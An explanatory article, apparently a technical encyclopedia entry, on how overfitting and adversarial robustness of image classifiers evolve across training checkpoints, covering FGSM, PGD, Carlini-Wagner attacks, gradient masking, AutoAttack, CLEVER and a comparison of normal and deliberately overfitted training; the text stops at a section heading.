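# How the training-validation gap and adversarial robustness change during neural network training

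## Training curves, overfitting and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, step by step using examples with known labels. The training-validation gap is the network's accuracy on its training examples minus its accuracy on examples kept out of training. Adversarial robustness is how well the network maintains its accuracy when an attacker makes small changes to the inputs to cause errors. Researchers have tracked both during training and found that they do not change together in any simple way.

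### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct labels. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and very large for a confident wrong one. In each optimization step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In a worked example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the training set has 1,000 examples in batches of 32, so an epoch takes 32 steps.

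The learning rate affects how far the weights move in each step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a multiplier on the change to each weight. Many training runs start with a high rate and cut it at fixed epochs. For example, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) cut it at epochs 100 and 150 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. A cut often causes a visible kink in the accuracy curves, because smaller steps let the weights fit the training data more closely. A change just after epoch 100 may therefore be due more to the cut than to the length of training.

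A checkpoint is a network's saved weights at one moment of training. Most published comparisons use either the final checkpoint or the best one, which scores highest on some selection set. The reported result should come from a different set, so experimenters divide their data in three. They fit the weights to the training set. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that the validation set is used to choose between models and tune settings such as the learning rate, and the test set is used to assess the resulting model. If someone picks the best of 200 checkpoints by validation accuracy, the choice depends partly on luck, so the chosen checkpoint's validation score is a little too high.

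### The training-validation gap

Write A_train(t) for accuracy on the training set at checkpoint t, and A_val(t) for accuracy on the validation set at the same checkpoint. The training-validation gap is then

G(t) = A_train(t) − A_val(t)

in percentage points. A real case comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who trained a network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It finished with 98% training accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, a gap of 18 points.

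A single figure like this doesn't show how the network got there. The numbers below are invented, but they follow a common textbook pattern.

| Epoch | A_train | A_val | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 2 |
| 20 | 80% | 74% | 6 |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| 100 | 98% | 78% | 20 |
| 150 | 100% | 75% | 25 |

The gap widens with each row of the table. Up to epoch 50, the network keeps improving on new images, but training accuracy rises faster than validation accuracy. After epoch 50, validation accuracy falls, so further training makes the network worse on new images. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would select epoch 5, the worst network in the table. A network with random weights would have an even smaller gap, roughly zero, because it would score about 10% on both sets with ten equally common classes.

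*generalization 3*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, says that a model overfits if some other model has a higher training error but a lower test error. This definition is stricter than the common one, since people often use "overfitting" for any large training-validation gap. If we use validation accuracy in place of test accuracy, the checkpoints at epochs 100 and 150 overfit, because the checkpoint at epoch 50 has lower training accuracy but higher validation accuracy. No checkpoint in the table compares this way with the one at epoch 20.

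Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, list among their students' misconceptions the belief that a model is overfitting whenever its training accuracy is higher than its validation accuracy. They point out that the literature offers no threshold at which a gap becomes overfitting, and they advise using the difference between validation loss and training loss instead of accuracy. The two measures can differ because a network that grows more confident in the same wrong answers has a rising validation loss but an unchanged validation accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's network had a training loss of 0.05 and a validation loss of 1.2, a larger contrast than its training accuracy of 98% and validation accuracy of 80% suggest. Accuracy is still useful for comparison with robustness, since most robustness results are reported in the same unit.

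G(t) is also only an estimate from finite samples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the true generalization gap against the expected loss over the whole population of possible inputs, and warns that treating the test-set difference as the same thing hides sampling noise, reuse of the test data and shifts in the distribution. The gap also stops being informative late in training. Deep classifiers can typically fit every training example, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes. Once A_train(t) reaches 100%, G(t) is 100 minus validation accuracy, so it adds no information to the validation curve.

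### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Accuracy on held-out images doesn't measure how a network classifies slightly altered versions of those images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that for every image they tried, they could construct a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. They named these images adversarial examples. The adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, left it at 51%.

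"Nearly identical" needs a measure. Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to each of the image's numbers. Two norms are in common use:

- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, whatever happens to the other numbers.

The radius, written ε, is the largest norm that the attacker's perturbation may have. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Rice and colleagues used an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets each number change by up to 0.031. A perturbation that changed every number by the maximum would have an l2 norm of about 1.74. Their l2 radius for the same images was 128/255, or about 0.5, which is enough to change one number by half its range or all of them by 0.009. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is also given,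 and neither norm matches human perception exactly.

### Three attacks

An attack is a procedure for finding δ. The three attacks below are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute gradients. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

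The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with the formula

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Each number in the image moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The reason so crude a step works lies in the number of dimensions. Suppose that a part of the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. With 784 inputs (an MNIST image), m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6, although no single input has moved by more than a quarter of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. At that radius Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM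 examples.

FGSM would be the best possible attack on a linear function. On a curved one the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

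where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity radius the projection is just clipping. Take a pixel value of 100 out of 255, a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. Four steps upward bring the pixel to 108; a fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the radius and may repeat the whole search from several. Mądry and colleagues ran up to 100,000 restarts on individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients to go on will rarely do much better than PGD. It is an empirical conjecture, and it can fail for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples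 exist.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the radius and look for the highest loss within it; their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, treat these as the two basic types of adversarial perturbation. Carlini and Wagner choose a wrong label as the target and minimize

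‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the target and zero once the target has caught up. (The l2 version uses the squared norm.) The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, δ stays tiny and the label does not change; if it is too large, the label changes but δ is bigger than it had to be. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. That is a great deal of computation for one image, but it yields an estimate of how far the image lies from the nearest point where the network's answer switches to the target.

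### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker can reach. For training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), this gives the objective

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

In practice, adversarial training alternates between the inner maximization, which is the attack, and the outer minimization, which trains the network. For each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs an attack, often PGD, on every image. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and takes one optimization step on the weights. Because each step changes the network slightly, the program has to compute new perturbations for every batch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that this takes up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, which explains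 the lasting interest in using single-step FGSM for the inner problem.

If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the radius could fool the network on the training examples. But attacks only approximate the maximum, so a low loss does not guarantee robustness even on those examples, and robustness on them may not extend to new images. Still, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

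### Two expectations about closer fitting

Fitting the training set more closely could plausibly make a network more robust or less, and the effect may depend on the stage of training. The arguments for both directions concern the decision boundary, the set of points where the network's answer switches from one label to another. An image is robust to perturbations within a given radius if the boundary is at least that far away.

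The first expectation is that fitting the training data closely makes a network more robust. A network that labels its training images correctly and with high confidence should give the same labels to points very close to them, and continued training, which keeps rewarding higher confidence, should move the decision boundary further away. Goodfellow and colleagues partly support this argument by noting that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can stay constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. But they add that standard training does not require this. The loss depends only on the network's output at the training points.

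The second expectation is that fitting the training data closely bends the decision boundary towards the data. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and surrounded by correctly labelled cats, the network has to carve out a small "dog" region to fit it, which leaves the neighbouring cats close to a new boundary. Early explanations of adversarial examples similarly blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. The main objection is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when, as in experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the two were trained on separate halves of the data. Errors caused by quirks of one training set should not carry over in this way. A complicated boundary is also not a bad sign in itself, since Mądry and colleagues argue that separating whole neighbourhoods of points can take a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone.

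The matter is hard to settle by comparing finished networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As training error fell from 21.2% to 10% and then 6.7%, the average distortion needed to make the classifier fail on the whole training set shrank from 0.14 to 0.1 and then 0.062. This trend seems to support the second expectation, but the differences in weight decay may explain it as well as the closeness of fit does. Also, two networks with hidden layers fitted the training set perfectly but needed distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, about the same as the last linear classifier. Other comparisons suggest the opposite of the second expectation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe work in which the distances from training points to the decision boundary predicted the generalization gap with good precision,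 and larger distances went with better generalization.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids part of this difficulty, because the architecture, data and penalty stay the same. It also allows for the possibility that both expectations are right at different times. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2014, during adversarial training on MNIST. The error on clean validation images had nearly flattened while the error on adversarial validation images was still changing, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

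## How robustness is measured at each checkpoint

Researchers track robustness during training by attacking checkpoints saved throughout one run. At each checkpoint they measure clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated radius. Besides the network, the resulting curve depends on the attack, the radius and which inputs the experimenter counts, and a poor choice of any of these three can create a false trend or hide a real one.

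### Saving and attacking the checkpoints

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network and save its weights at set times.
2. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on the training set, the validation set and the clean test images.
3. Attack each checkpoint on the same test images, with the same norm, radius, number of steps and number of random restarts.
4. Count an image as robust only if the checkpoint classifies it correctly both without a perturbation and under every perturbation that the attack produced.
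5. Repeat the whole run with other random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the batches.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what the curve can show. Even spacing suits runs of a few hundred epochs, with extra checkpoints wherever the learning rate changes. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that robust test error dipped immediately after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose for the rest of training. Someone who saved weights every 50 epochs could miss the dip. Logarithmic spacing suits changes that take ten or a hundred times as long as the initial fitting. If 100 checkpoints are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale between step 100 and step 1,000,000, half of them come before step 10,000. With checkpoints every 10,000 steps, only one would cover that period. The drawback of logarithmic spacing is that the last two checkpoints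 are about 88,000 steps apart, so a sudden change between them could go unseen.

Small changes in the curve may be noise. With 1,000 test images and a robust accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Using the same images at every checkpoint reduces this noise in comparisons within a run, but doesn't remove the differences between runs. Averaging over seeds can also hide sudden drops. Suppose robust accuracy drops from 40% to zero at epoch 10 in one run, epoch 14 in a second and epoch 18 in a third. The mean falls in three moderate steps even though each run collapsed in a single step, so it helps to plot the runs separately.

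Step 4 can also overestimate robustness, because the attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations and may miss ones that would fool the network. Measured robust accuracy on a set of images is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

### Fresh attacks and fixed adversarial examples

A fresh white-box attack uses the gradients of each checkpoint to make adversarial examples for that checkpoint. The alternative is to compute one set of adversarial examples, on a single checkpoint or a separate network, and test every checkpoint on it. The fixed set takes far less compute because it needs only one round of attacks.

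Fresh attacks estimate how well each checkpoint withstands an attacker who has its weights, while a fixed set of adversarial examples shows how the network's answers at those points change during training. Suppose an attacker finds the smallest perturbations that fool the checkpoint from epoch 10. The perturbed images lie just across that checkpoint's decision boundary. By epoch 30 the boundary has shifted, many of those images are back on the correct side, and accuracy on the fixed set has risen. New adversarial examples may still lie just as close to the original images in other directions, so the rise shows that the boundary moved but not that it moved farther from the original images. This limitation applies to the next section's comparison of normal and deliberately overfitted training, which reuses fixed examples.

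A fixed set of adversarial examples is still useful for checking fresh attacks. If a checkpoint misclassifies a fixed example within the radius, it isn't robust on that image, even if the fresh attack failed. So if accuracy on the fixed set is lower than accuracy under a fresh attack on the same images, the fresh attack is too weak.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, used both methods in one experiment. They trained a small network on MNIST with FGSM adversarial training, and at each stage they divided the loss on fresh FGSM examples by the loss on the same images without a perturbation. The ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 training steps, which means the attack was now lowering the loss. They also kept a fixed set of FGSM examples, computed with a perturbation radius of 0.3 on a separate, normally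 trained network. The loss on this set began to rise just as the ratio began to fall. Judged by the fresh examples alone, the network would have seemed to be growing more robust, but it was getting worse on adversarial images made with another network. With multi-step adversarial training, the ratio rose and levelled off, and the loss on the fixed set did not show this rise.

### Which inputs count

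Papers often report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and they don't all divide by the same number of images. Suppose two checkpoints are tested on 100 images. Checkpoint A classifies 80 correctly and still classifies 40 of those correctly under attack, while checkpoint B classifies 60 correctly and still classifies 36 of those correctly under attack. A has the higher robust accuracy over all 100 images, 40% to B's 36%, but attacks also succeed more often on the images it originally classified correctly, 50% of the time compared with 40% for B.

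| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Attack success, counting all inputs | 60% | 64% |
| Attack success, counting only inputs first classified correctly | 50% | 40% |

Both success rates are correct, but they rank the checkpoints differently. The first is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it includes images that the checkpoint got wrong before any attack. A is more robust by this measure because it gives more correct answers under attack. The second is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong. B is more robust by this measure because it loses 24 of 60, while A loses 40 of 80.

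Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for B. A rise in robust accuracy early in training may therefore come entirely from higher clean accuracy. The share that stays correct can also mislead on its own. A network that gives every image the same label has 10% clean accuracy on ten equally common classes, but no attack can change its answers, so the attack success rate on its correctly classified images is 0%. Even for two useful checkpoints, the rates may describe different images. B's 60 correct images may be mostly easy ones, whereas A's 80 include harder images close to the decision boundary. Comparing only images that both checkpoints classify correctly removes this difference.

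In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) define a related measure, consistency, as the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, right or wrong. They needed it because they were switching off parts of trained networks, which also damaged clean accuracy. That alone would have lowered robust accuracy, because fewer correct answers were left to attack. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest internal activations to zero cut clean accuracy from 63% to 26% and consistency from 59% to 2%. But consistency has the same weakness as the second success rate, since a network with a constant output would score 100%.

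### A radius that shows the change

Robust accuracy can look flat across checkpoints even when robustness is changing, if the perturbation radius is poorly chosen. Suppose the smallest l-infinity perturbation that fools the network on a typical image grows from 0.004 to 0.012 between two checkpoints. At a radius of 0.0005, the network still classifies nearly all the same images correctly under attack at both checkpoints, so robust accuracy just follows clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.05, it misclassifies almost every image under attack at both. The increase shows clearly only at a radius between 0.004 and 0.012.

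The test also becomes meaningless beyond a certain radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l-infinity radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always predicting the most common class.

The useful range of perturbation radii depends on the data and the type of training. Vivek and Babu attacked MNIST digits at 0.3, about ten times the radius of 8/255 that Rice and colleagues used for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Fahradyan and colleagues, whose networks had no adversarial training, chose 0.03 for MNIST and only 0.0025 for CIFAR-10. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255 would probably have robust accuracy near zero throughout training, which would hide any change in its robustness. Plotting robust accuracy at several radii avoids this problem. Plotting the median size of the smallest successful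 perturbation, found with an attack such as Carlini and Wagner's, also avoids it but takes more computation.

### Gradient masking late in training

Gradient masking occurs when gradients fail to reveal adversarial examples that exist. It first drew attention as a flaw in defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on it. They distinguish three causes: operations that have no gradient or a wrong one, randomness in the network, and gradients that explode or vanish. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. This suits a series of checkpoints because masking can build up gradually during a run.

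Gradients can vanish in a network that has no defence at all. Take two classes and let z be the logit margin, which is the correct label's logit (its raw score, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities) minus the other label's logit. The cross-entropy loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−z))

and its gradient with respect to the image x is

∇ₓL = −[1 / (1 + e^z)] · ∇ₓz

The attacker needs the direction of ∇ₓz, because moving against it lowers the margin. The factor in front of ∇ₓz changes only the length of the gradient. It is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.0067 at z = 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20. The factor tends to shrink late in a run because larger margins keep lowering the training loss.

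This defeats any attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient. If ∇ₓz has length 10 and the step multiplier is 1, the first step has length 0.067 at z = 5 but only 0.00000002 at z = 20. A hundred steps starting at z = 20 hardly move the image, so the experimenter records it as robust. FGSM and l-infinity PGD avoid this problem by using only the sign of each gradient component, which stays the same when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. An l2 attack that rescales each gradient to a fixed length also avoids it.

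Rounding limits how much taking the sign helps. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At z = 20 the correct label's probability is 1 minus 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the computer stores it as exactly 1. Depending on how the program computes the loss, the gradient then either becomes exactly zero, so its sign is zero and the image doesn't change, or loses the part that comes from the correct label's logit, so the attack moves the image in a partly wrong direction. The factor itself becomes too small to store as a 32-bit number above a margin of roughly 104, and as a 16-bit number above about 17. Taking the sign also doesn't help when the gradient's direction was misleading from the start, as in the single-step adversarial training that Vivek and Babu studied.

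This kind of masking is a particular problem for research on long training runs because it makes robustness appear to rise late in a run, after training and test accuracy have levelled off, which is also when some researchers report real gains.

### Other losses, AutoAttack and larger radii

The simplest remedy is to have the attack maximize a different loss. *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* recommends a loss that is easy to optimize and consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. With two classes, cross-entropy is consistent because it rises whenever z falls, but it is hard to optimize when z is large. With three or more classes, it isn't consistent either. For example, probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others give a correct prediction with a loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0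 give a wrong prediction with a loss of only 0.71. A margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids both problems because it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong and its gradient doesn't contain the factor 1/(1+e^z).

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a margin divided by a difference between logits, so scaling up all the logits doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. Square doesn't use gradients, so it still works when they vanish. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies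 it correctly under all four attacks.

Fahradyan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on checkpoints throughout training because earlier work on late gains in robustness had relied on PGD alone. They gave each of the three gradient-based attacks 10 steps and 5 restarts, and Square 2,000 queries per image. Ten steps is few compared with the 40 that Vivek and Babu used for PGD on MNIST. Fahradyan and colleagues left Square out when they tested language models. Square is the only one of the four attacks that works without gradients, so their check for gradient masking is weaker for text than for images.

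Another way to check an attack is to increase the perturbation radius. The attack's success rate should rise with the radius and reach 100% when the perturbation is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues list failures of either kind among the warning signs of gradient masking, along with random sampling that finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Passing the radius check proves little, because an attack that works well at large radii may still miss many adversarial examples at the radius of interest.

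No fixed collection of attacks suits every network. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) provide a checklist of common errors, but they warn that completing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a thorough evaluation and that following it blindly may do harm. *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* argues that no one can automate attacks adapted to a particular defence. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable minimum for a series of checkpoints. If measured robustness rises surprisingly, it makes sense to test the checkpoints just before and after the rise more thoroughly, using more attack steps, other losses and adversarial examples transferred between them.

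### CLEVER

Attacks give only an upper limit on the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example, since a better attack might find a closer one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower limit without running any attack.

In one dimension, if the logit margin at an image is 6 and changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image at least 2 units to bring the margin to zero. More generally, let g(x) be the correct label's logit minus that of label j, and let L be the largest slope of g within a distance R of the image. A perturbation that is smaller than g(x)/L and no larger than R cannot raise label j's logit above the correct label's. Strictly, the calculation starts from the label the network predicts, which g(x) assumes is correct, so the experimenter has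 to leave out misclassified images, as Weng and colleagues did.

The difficulty lies in finding L, because nobody can check the slope at every point. Weng and colleagues sampled 1,024 random points around the image, recorded the steepest slope among them, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for the maxima of bounded quantities, to the 500 maxima and took its upper end as their estimate of L. The score is

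CLEVER = min( g(x) / L, R )

where R was 5. For an untargeted score, they took the smallest value over all wrong labels. This requires 512,000 gradients for each image and wrong label, so applying it to dozens of checkpoints usually means using fewer samples.

Doubling all the logits doubles both g and L and leaves the score unchanged, which is an advantage late in training. But the score only estimates a lower limit, and the estimate can be too high. Weng and colleagues compared the l2 score with the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on ImageNet photographs. For the Inception-v3 network with the least likely label as the target, the score exceeded the attack's perturbation on 25% of the images, so it was not a valid lower limit for those images. The figure was 4% for two other networks, and Weng and colleagues report that the errors were fairly small. The choice of R may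 add to the problem, because in thousands of dimensions nearly all points drawn uniformly from a ball lie close to its surface. With R = 5, the samples for a CIFAR-10 image are therefore about 5 units away from it, although Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with an average perturbation of 0.195.

Goodfellow (2018) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. A staircase function is placed in front of an ordinary, fragile network and rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network's outputs hardly change, but the slope is now zero at almost every point. The slope is therefore zero at the random samples, the estimate of L is zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. CLEVER assumes a limited slope, which a staircase doesn't have, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps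 with very steep ramps satisfies the assumption and causes the same failure. He added that numerical rounding can have a similar effect in ordinary networks when their internal units saturate, and that the user gets no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that their score uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax function, and that random sampling is likely to escape small regions of masked gradients. For a known staircase, they compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. They tested this on an ImageNet network whose input colours were reduced from 8 bits to 3. With the second most likely label as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer inflated it. This method requires knowing that the staircase is there. The score could still fail silently, because saturation inside a network can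 develop during training without anyone having built it in. A cluster of scores at exactly R is suspect for that reason, and also because the cap hides any further differences between checkpoints.

### Loss sensitivity and empirical robustness

The manual of a widely used software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), defines two cheaper scores alongside CLEVER. Loss sensitivity is the average length of the loss gradient over n test images:

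LS = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

The average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input estimates how fast the loss rises when an input changes slightly, so a lower value should mean a more robust network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports this use by reporting a one-to-one empirical relationship between average gradient length and vulnerability to attack.

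When the network's confidence changes during training, loss sensitivity can change even if robustness doesn't. In the two-class case, multiplying all the logits by 4 raises a margin of 5 to 20 without changing the network's answer to any image or moving its decision boundary. But ∇ₓz becomes 4 times as long while the factor in front of it falls from 0.0067 to 2 × 10⁻⁹, so that image's loss gradient becomes about 800,000 times shorter. Errors instead raise the average loss sensitivity. If the slope is the same, an image that the network gets wrong at z = −5 adds as much to the average as 148 images that it gets right at z = 5. Loss sensitivity on test images can therefore rise because the network makes more confident mistakes, even if an attacker needs perturbations of the same size as before.

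Empirical robustness is the average relative size of the perturbation in successful attacks:

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ over i in I of ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

where x′ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ and I is the set of images whose predicted label the attack changed. A higher value should mean that the attacker has to make larger changes. The trouble is that images on which the attack fails drop out of the average. Suppose that an attack fools an early checkpoint on all 100 test images, with an average relative perturbation of 0.05. Later it fools the network on only the 10 most fragile images, with an average of 0.03. The score has fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, although 90 images now resist the attack. If the attack always uses the full radius, as basic FGSM does, the score has another flaw. Every l-infinity perturbation then has the same size, apart from clipping, and the score depends only on which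 images the attack fools. The number of successful attacks should always accompany it.

The scores can contradict each other on the same network. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) applied the toolbox to networks that identify internet-connected devices. After adversarial training, loss sensitivity rose from 5.14 to 6.84, which suggests less robustness, while empirical robustness rose from 0.0616 to 0.0648, which suggests slightly more. This may be because adversarial training made the network less confident, which increases the size of the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary closer to the inputs.

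## Normal and deliberately overfitted training compared epoch by epoch

Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) trained one small network design normally, with validation accuracy rising to the end of training, and also made it deliberately overfit, with validation accuracy peaking early and then falling. They measured robustness after every epoch and concluded that the overfitted networks were more robust. The measurements do differ between the two kinds of training, but the main attack result comes from adversarial examples made on a single checkpoint and reused on all the others. This procedure could produce the same difference between equally robust networks.

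### The fitting-generalization hypothesis

Two of the three researchers had proposed the underlying idea earlier. In *Adversarial Examples are a Manifestation of the Fitting-Generalization Trade-off*, Deniz, Vallez and Bueno (2019) argued that adversarial examples come from an inescapable trade-off between fitting the training examples and generalizing to new ones. They supported this with experiments comparing robustness with the degree of fitting. They considered only adversarial examples made from images that the classifier already recognized, and the 2021 experiment kept this restriction.

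Pedraza and colleagues explain the idea with a thought experiment in which adversarial examples made from the training images serve as the test set. The network has never seen these examples, but they can be arbitrarily close to images it was trained on. Overfitting usually reduces accuracy on new images, but it might improve accuracy on these if the close fit extends to each training image's immediate neighbours. This argument may not apply to the experiment, however, because the experiment attacked test images, which may be far from any training image. A network can memorize its training set without moving its decision boundary away from the test images.

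Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) had reached a different view in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They distinguish ordinary adversarial examples, which leave the data manifold (roughly the set of realistic images), from on-manifold examples, which stay within it. They report that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalization, and that ordinary robustness is independent of generalization. If they are right, we should not be able to infer anything about robustness to attacks such as FGSM and PGD from a loss of validation accuracy alone.

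The Spanish group had already tested its hypothesis in 2020. According to Pedraza and colleagues, that study found overfitted models were more robust and generalized less well, but it examined only the first and last epochs, so it could not show what happened between them. It also had no normally trained network for comparison, so a change in robustness might have come from training in general rather than from overfitting. The 2021 experiment addressed both problems.

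### Two ways of training the same network

Pedraza and colleagues trained LeNet, an early and very small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Both datasets have ten classes, but STL-10 has larger images (96 × 96 pixels) and only 5,000 of them for training, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They divided each training set into five parts and trained five times, each time validating on a different part and training on the other four. Each STL-10 network therefore learned from only 4,000 images.

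In the normal regime, training lasted 35 epochs and the last epoch usually had the best validation accuracy. For the overfitted regime, the researchers kept the same architecture but raised the learning rate to 0.0024. Training accuracy reached about 90% to 100%, while validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5. They treated the higher rate as a shortcut to the behaviour they would have got by training for much longer at a low rate, which would have taken a great deal of computation.

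For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and attacked it on test images that it classified correctly. That checkpoint is called the source below. They used three untargeted attacks, for which any wrong label counts as a success:

- Carlini and Wagner's attack, set to the minimum confidence, so that it looks for a small perturbation that only just changes the label
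- FGSM with a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1
- PGD with the same maximum change

Each checkpoint in the run then classified the same adversarial images, and the attack success rate was the share it misclassified. The source checkpoint was usually from epoch 35 in the normal regime and from between epochs 5 and 10 in the overfitted one.

| | Normal regime | Overfitted regime |
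|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | rises over 35 epochs | falls from about epoch 5 |
| Usual source checkpoint | epoch 35 | epochs 5–10 |
| Carlini-Wagner success | rises with test accuracy | settles at about 50–60% |
| FGSM and PGD success | high throughout | high throughout |
| CLEVER on STL-10 | 0.4–1.0 | 1.0–5.0 in the last epochs |
| Loss sensitivity on CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.4 | 2.0–9.0 |
| Empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 | nearly constant, falls slightly | nearly constant, rises slightly |

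### Attack success across the epochs

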